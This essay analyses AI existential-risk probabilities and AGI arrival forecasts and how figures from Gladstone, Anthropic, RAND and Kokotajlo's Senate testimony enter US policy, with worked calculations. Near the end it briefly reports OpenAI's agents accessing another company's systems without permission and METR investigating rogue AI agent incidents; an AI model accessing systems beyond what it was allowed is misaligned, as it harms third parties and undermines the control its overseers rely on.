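In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given 2.13% for the same kind of catastrophe, and AI specialists around four times as much. The overlap does not show that estimates stayed stable, because the forecasters were different people and the 2026 figures depend on how fast AI progresses.

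The panel's answers show how a p(doom) could change with evidence. An expert who holds both conditional figures should revise her overall estimate whenever she changes her mind about the speed of progress. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, with slow progress as the only alternative, her estimate should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. Readers who see only a single published p(doom) can't check whether she has made that change.

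### Should governments use these numbers at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such figures should play no part in public decisions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using thousands of small impacts and the physics of collisions. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call its estimated probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", based only on personal judgement.

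A good track record could in principle justify trusting someone's judgement, but they argue that it can't reveal exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the right probability, and another who does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule.

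Narayanan and Kapoor's number is so large because their two forecasters answer different questions, most of them not about rare events. Testing forecasters on the same rare events is far easier. Suppose one person gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a one in a million chance, and none of them happens. The record then favours the second person by 1/0.99³⁰⁰, or about 20 to 1, so people can detect this kind of exaggeration. But nobody has a record on hundreds of events that resemble AI extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill on other questions might not carry over.

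If the tournament were repeated, its bonuses would probably also turn the published figures into anchors. The bonuses rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, and the published medians would be an obvious guide to those answers. Participants would therefore have a reason to stay close to the medians whatever they believed.

Rowe and Beard's review of methods is more favorable to numerical estimates, but it distinguishes estimates that people need for predicting a disaster from those that only rank risks or help groups coordinate. A rough placeholder that everyone accepts may be enough for coordination, but it causes problems when someone uses it in a cost-benefit calculation, which needs much more accuracy. Rowe and Beard add that a wrong or overconfident number can lead to a worse outcome than having none.

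Grace's answer to this kind of criticism is that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future. A government that leaves out the probability still makes the guess, but nobody can inspect it. Suppose that a measure would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and that the government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The measure is worth its cost if

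*p* × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion > $100 billion,

that is, if *p* is above 1 in 8,000. A government that refuses is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the measure would not work. Ministers may have good reasons for either view, but they would have to state them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction, since even a 1% chance of billions of deaths outweighs most drawbacks. They think governments should instead choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also work if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because choosing only policies that suit a negligible risk relies on the risk being small.

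Grace is right that leaving out the number does not remove the assumption, but that does not make any particular number reliable. Both 0.38% and 3% are far above 1 in 8,000, so in this example the government could decide without choosing between them. It would do better to examine the claim that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, which is just as much a guess but easier to study.

### Anchoring or scarce evidence

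Scarce evidence is enough to explain why months of argument changed so few minds. If answering the best available question about 2030 would close only a twentieth of the gap, there is little reason to expect eight weeks of discussion to close much more.

It does not explain why the sceptics are so sure. Under the rule Carlsmith used to limit future changes of mind, someone who says 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned group's 20% is correct. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and had access to the other side's best arguments. When evidence is this thin, so much confidence that the other group is wrong is hard to justify. The rule constrains the concerned group much less, since a person who would otherwise say 25% could give the sceptics a 20% chance of being right and still end up at 20%.

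Lack of exposure to the arguments is not a good explanation either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. But the sceptics in FRI's project learned about it and hardly changed their estimates. FRI thinks they started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each group seems attached to a general view of the world, and its probability estimate follows from that view.

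The evidence of anchoring on the numbers themselves is weaker. One tournament participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme view and did not want to go above it. The list of earlier estimates shown to participants may have had that effect on some people, but the superforecasters saw the same list, and their median was less than a tenth of its most common figure. FRI could test this by showing the list to only half of the participants next time.

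Anchoring is easier to see among the people who repeat these figures. Carlsmith doubled his estimate in about a year, while others kept using the old one. Grace's 2023 survey no longer supported most versions of the "half of AI researchers" claim. Writers who copied these numbers usually had no reasons of their own for them, so new evidence gave them nothing to revise.

After the tournament, FRI ran a follow-up that offers a better test of whether the forecasters themselves are keeping old estimates. It asked 78 superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. If extinction by AI requires AGI, those answers imply that they gave AGI at most about a 23% chance of arriving by 2070. Superforecasters on FRI's 2026 panel put that chance at 40% or more, though they used a looser definition of AGI. If the 2022 group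 now agrees with them and thinks AGI is as dangerous as it did before, its estimate of extinction should be at least 0.4%. A forecaster who holds both views and still says 0.225% is keeping an old number that her own reasoning no longer supports.

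## Which figures reach policy documents and how long they stay

An outdated number can mislead a forecaster's readers, but a government can also build it into a plan or a law. How much harm that does depends on how the government uses the number, and an easy test is to imagine the document without it. Some figures are only illustrative, and deleting them would not change the document's recommendations or the reasons for them. Others justify urgency, and without them it would still be possible to argue for acting, but harder to argue for acting this year. In a few cases a rule depends on the figure, so changing the number changes what somebody must legally do. Only these figures have legal force, and people have to obey them until the law changes, even if nobody still believes them.

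American policy papers since 2024 contain several forecasts. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) summarises an action plan on AI risk that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for ideas. Later that month, Jim Mitre of RAND gave Senate testimony, published as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). RAND published a review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues in early 2026. Kokotajlo published his 30 September testimony to a Senate subcommittee as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026).

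| Document | Forecast | Whose judgement | Use | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's full plan, February 2024 | 4–20% chance that an AI incident has "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 | Five to ten company staff | Colour | The year ended |
| Gladstone's summary, February 2024 | AGI by 2030 or earlier | Public statements by AI companies | Urgency | Still open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | The company and its chief executive | Urgency | In January 2026, as soon as one to two years away |
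| Mitre, March 2025 | AI equal to a million top programmers "in the next few years", with no probability | A hypothetical scenario | Urgency | Still open |
| Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 | 2047; the 2030s; or one to four years away | A survey; models and prediction markets; company heads and others | Urgency | Several forecasters moved earlier from April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | About a 50% chance that companies automate all AI research by the end of 2028 | His own guess | Urgency | In November, a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

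None of these forecasts determines what anybody must legally do.

### Gladstone's 4% to 20%

Gladstone's range of 4% to 20% was widely quoted but rested on very little evidence. The company had asked staff at leading AI companies for their private estimates, and it described the answers as informal and likely to be biased, according to Egan's CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. A co-author of the report later said that they had asked only "5-10" people and that the 20% was "slightly more anomalous" (*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg, 2024). If eight people had answered 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 20%, for example, the published range would be the same but the median would be 5%. The co-author also said that the people working on the most advanced systems had given the higher numbers, so the high answers may have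 been better informed.

The range was also easy to mistake for a p(doom), but it covered a single year, and an incident could have global and irreversible effects without killing most people. Over ten years, a steady yearly risk of 4% adds up to 34%, and a risk of 20% adds up to 89%. Both are far above the 5% that AI researchers typically give for the worst long-run outcome. Egan's story also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance of extinction within three decades and a survey in which 42% of company heads, a share of people rather than a probability, said AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years.

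In their summary, Harris and colleagues omit the range. They base the case for government action on how severe and irreversible the worst outcomes would be, and call the timescale and degree of risk "highly uncertain". The State Department said the plan did not represent the government's views, but the department's name gave the figure much of its authority in the press.

A forecast for 2024 expires, so anyone who wants a figure for 2027 has to ask for a new one, which isn't true of a p(doom) with no date. The 2024 outcome is weak evidence about which forecast was better, though. No AI incident that year is generally thought to have had global and irreversible effects, which favours the person who said 4% over the person who said 20% by only 1.2 to 1 (0.96 / 0.80).

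Gladstone's arrival date mattered more to its argument. Harris and colleagues wrote that all the leading companies had declared "an intent or expectation" to reach AGI by the end of the decade or earlier. That wording doesn't distinguish companies that had predicted the date from those that were only aiming for it. They cited, among other sources, company blog posts and a news story about the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that human-level AI might be "just a few years" away. In the full plan, Gladstone noted that companies may have reasons to exaggerate what they will soon be able to do, and that regulation could "prove harmful" if AI developed more slowly than expected.

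### Example numbers that could become rules

A different number in Gladstone's plan was much closer to becoming law. Harris and colleagues proposed that regulators use a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that matches the best existing one. Their example aimed for a breakout timeline of 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. They expected regulators to choose their own thresholds and update them. Some commentators still mistook the example figures for recommendations, and Gladstone had to correct them.

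The warning about updating matters because a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. If training a system takes *C* operations and the law limits an actor to *R* operations a month, the breakout time is *C* / *R* months. Suppose a regulator sets *R* to make this 18 months, and better methods then cut *C* to a third of its previous value every year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has measured for leading models. If *R* stays the same, the breakout time falls to 6 months after one year and 2 months after two. To keep it at 18 months, the regulator would have to cut *R* by two-thirds every year.

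Even if the regulator did that, GPT-4 would remain the benchmark for a dangerous system long after better models appeared. Turing's 30% figure became a pass mark for his test in much the same way.

### How Anthropic's date lost its hedges

In October 2024, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. Anthropic later cited this essay in its submission to the White House and on its website.

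| When | Wording | What kind of date it is |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | As early as 2026, possibly much longer | Earliest plausible date |
| March 2025, submission | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Earliest plausible date |
| March 2025, introduction to the submission | Will be built "during this Administration" | Latest date, January 2029 |
| Website announcement of the submission | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected date |
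| January 2026, new essay | As soon as one to two years away | Earliest plausible date |

The clearest distortion is in the website announcement, where Anthropic attributed an expected date of late 2026 or early 2027 to Amodei's essay. He had given 2026 only as the earliest possibility. Greenberg found the same kind of change in medical papers, though here the company was citing its own chief executive.

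The submission defines "powerful AI" as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a person does, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots. People could argue in December 2026 over how much of this exists already. AI has made a breakthrough in mathematics but still struggles to run a business, so the date has not clearly proved wrong. The January 2026 essay, which Fortune (2026) describes, put powerful AI about as far away as the first essay had 15 months earlier. This proves little, because the forecast gave only an earliest date, and the author can say he never called that date likely.

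Anthropic used its predicted date for powerful AI to urge the government to act quickly. Most of its requests, such as testing AI for national security risks and protecting AI companies from theft, would be useful even if powerful AI took until 2037. Its proposed national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 depends more on timing. The company expected a single training run to need about five gigawatts by then. If the White House had adopted the target, permitting agencies would have had a 2027 deadline. Anthropic would have benefited from the extra power, which is a reason to check its projection independently, though that interest doesn't make the projection wrong.

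In its submission, the company also forecasts "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A footnote cites the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Readers could easily assume that the cited experts endorsed the two-to-four-year timeline, but the company may have cited them only for the risks.

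### A date that lasted six weeks

Kokotajlo told senators it was unclear when companies would automate the whole process of AI research. He said it could happen "any year now" and that his own guess was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Forty-one days later, his project published a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. The Senate record still contains only the earlier estimate.

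Senators could have followed his advice without knowing the date. He asked for more openness from AI companies on the basis of past events, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AI agents and had only six days on the premises. He also asked the government to move computing power away from AI research, citing estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for it. He suggested reducing that share to, "for example, 10%".

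The second request depends more on the date, since few people would slow research sharply today to prepare for something 40 years away. But if Congress wrote the cap into law, only the 10% figure, not the 2028 date, would have legal force. A company whose total computing power doubled every year would regain its original amount of research computing after log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 years. Whether the cap should be 10% or 5% would then depend on how fast computing power was growing, which the testimony doesn't include.

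Mitre had avoided the problem by asking the Senate what the government would do if, in the next few years, a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. Officials can work through that scenario without believing any particular date, and it won't be obsolete six weeks later, but it doesn't help them decide how much money to spend on it.

### Rules that need no forecast

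Some legal measures proposed in late 2026 include no arrival dates. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The ban would be the same whether superintelligence is two years away or forty. Forecasts may affect how hard legislators push for the ban, but its legal effect would depend on how it defines superintelligence. If the definition required a system to be better than the best humans at everything, a company could try to stay within the law by leaving its system slightly worse at one thing.

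Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing at which Kokotajlo testified, argued for liability, saying "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In July, OpenAI's agents had accessed the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without permission. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law and asked a court to forbid further unauthorized access. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The court can decide the case without a forecast of AI's arrival date, because the harm has already occurred.

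Liability works less well for disasters larger than a company can pay for, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. The firm therefore has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the accident.

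Legislators could close the gap by requiring companies to buy insurance, but insurers would need a probability to set the premiums. If premiums were based on a number in a statute, a figure as weak as Gladstone's range could become a legal anchor. Capability tests avoid this problem because evaluators can run them before anything goes wrong, but the tests still need thresholds, which can become outdated.

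### RAND's advice on planning

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise officials to treat specific years as tentative. They rate point predictions of AGI's arrival "low" for robustness, because nobody has a track record and small differences in the inputs change the results a lot. They rate the general shift towards earlier dates "high". Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think officials should plan for AGI the same way, with short timelines among the scenarios.

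They also warn against the tendency to "anchor planning on comfortable, seemingly probable futures". AGI in 2050 is a comfortable assumption for an agency in 2026 because it requires no new money or awkward legislation soon. They argue that planning for the harder case often produces tools that are also useful in the easier one.

That is convincing for technical staff, testing laboratories and ways of tracking AI progress, but less so for strict rules introduced early. Sarma and colleagues themselves list the drawbacks of such rules, including compliance bills that large companies can afford and small ones cannot, and research that nobody pursues because of the rules. They therefore match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems have been shown to do and whether that makes attacks easier in practice. Support for research should continue whatever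 the timeline. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI affects jobs, as long as governments build the systems to deliver it beforehand.

The RAND paper understates the importance of dates when it says the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 is of "limited operational consequence". By its own account, expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government that started in 2026 and needed three years would be ready for 2030 but not for 2027.

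The RAND review also shows that policy papers can lose details even when they are meant to clear up confusion. It explains the late date for full automation of labour in Katja Grace's survey, 2116, by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace's question asked when automation would become *feasible*, whether or not anyone adopted it. An official who relied on the RAND explanation would think that the puzzling 69-year gap in the survey had a simple cause. Like some newspapers, the review also gives 2027 instead of 2028 as the starting point for Kokotajlo's late-2025 revision. AI models wrote most of the review's text, and people checked it.

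### Do officials need a central estimate?

There is a reasonable case that early guesses about AI persist in later forecasts and policy documents. A budget has to specify staff numbers, and a testing centre needs an opening date. If the government publishes no estimate of AI's arrival date, each department will probably use one anyway, perhaps from the company that wrote to it most recently. A single official date would at least be public, so people could criticise it and notice when it changed.

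Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities. A defence ministry that plans for ten possible crises has to divide its money among them, and it will usually give more to the likelier ones.

Shared estimates can also help people coordinate. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on it, so firms, investors and governments could plan together. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. A department preparing for AGI can't make its forecast come true by spending more, as chipmakers could, and an official date might encourage AI companies to race towards it.

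The bigger problem is that a median is often the wrong number for the decision. Suppose that a government needs three years to build a testing centre and must decide at the end of 2026 whether to start now or in a year's time. Starting now makes the centre ready at the end of 2029 instead of 2030, so the extra year helps only if AGI arrives during 2030. If the centre would then prevent $10 billion of harm, and starting early costs an extra $300 million, the government should start now if the chance of AGI arriving in 2030 is above

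$300 million / $10 billion = 3%.

One forecaster with a median of 2030 might spread her probability smoothly across the years and give 2030 an 8% chance. Another with the same median might think that AI companies will either succeed by 2029 or stall for decades, and give 2030 only 2%. An official who knew only the median could not tell whether to start now, as the first forecast suggests, or wait, as the second does.

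Officials do need numbers, and the most useful ones are probabilities for particular periods, each with a definition of what is supposed to arrive. Governments could publish them in a table like the hypothetical forecaster's earlier, and name whoever is responsible for it. People remember a single year more easily, so they are more likely to keep citing it after the reasons for it no longer hold.

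### Triggers and review dates

Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials decide in advance which events would make them reconsider a plan. For plans that assume AGI is far away, they suggest reconsidering if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks without help, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. This should reduce under-reaction, because an agency that has named these events will find it harder to explain away the evidence.

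Whether the second trigger has been met depends heavily on how it is measured. If AI makes a researcher *f* times as fast, one simple way to count the share of her old work that it has automated is 1 − 1/*f*. By this formula, the 12-fold speed-up reported by some Anthropic staff gives 92%, far past the trigger, while the 1.3-fold speed-up implied by the answers of OpenAI's researchers gives 23%. Both companies use similar tools, and an agency could pick whichever figure suited its existing plan. Much of the data that would settle the matter belongs to the companies the agency might want to regulate.

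Sarma and colleagues propose triggers but caution against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people cannot specify in advance what each threshold will mean. A sensible compromise is for a trigger to force a review but leave the response open. But reviewers can simply confirm the old plan, as managers of the NHS programme did when they kept the 2010 date after two years of missed milestones. The agency should at least have to publish its reasons and say what further evidence would change its mind.

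Fixed review dates do not depend on anyone agreeing that a trigger has occurred. The right interval depends on how quickly the figure goes out of date. If the computation needed to match a given AI system falls threefold a year, a limit that regulators review every two years can be too loose by a factor of up to nine. That factor is up to three with yearly reviews and about 1.3 with quarterly ones.

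Sarma and colleagues think that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and again about a year later, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved four times between the two editions, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project then published new forecasts in April, August and November 2026. A small team can update its forecasts more easily than an international assessment with many outside reviewers can. Officials could use the annual report for evidence and a separate, frequently updated page for forecasts.

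For figures in a law, legislators could go further and make the number lapse unless regulators renew it, so that someone would have to defend it each time. But a safeguard could then disappear because an agency was short of staff or Congress was deadlocked, without anyone having decided to remove it. It would be safer for the figure to change automatically, by a published formula, until regulators replace it.

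The formula would need an input of its own, and that could become the new anchor. Suppose that in 2020 a law had tightened a limit on computing power by assuming that algorithms improve 30% a year, as Cotra did. If they really improved 200% a year, the limit would have been too loose after three years by a factor of

(3 / 1.3)³ ≈ 12.
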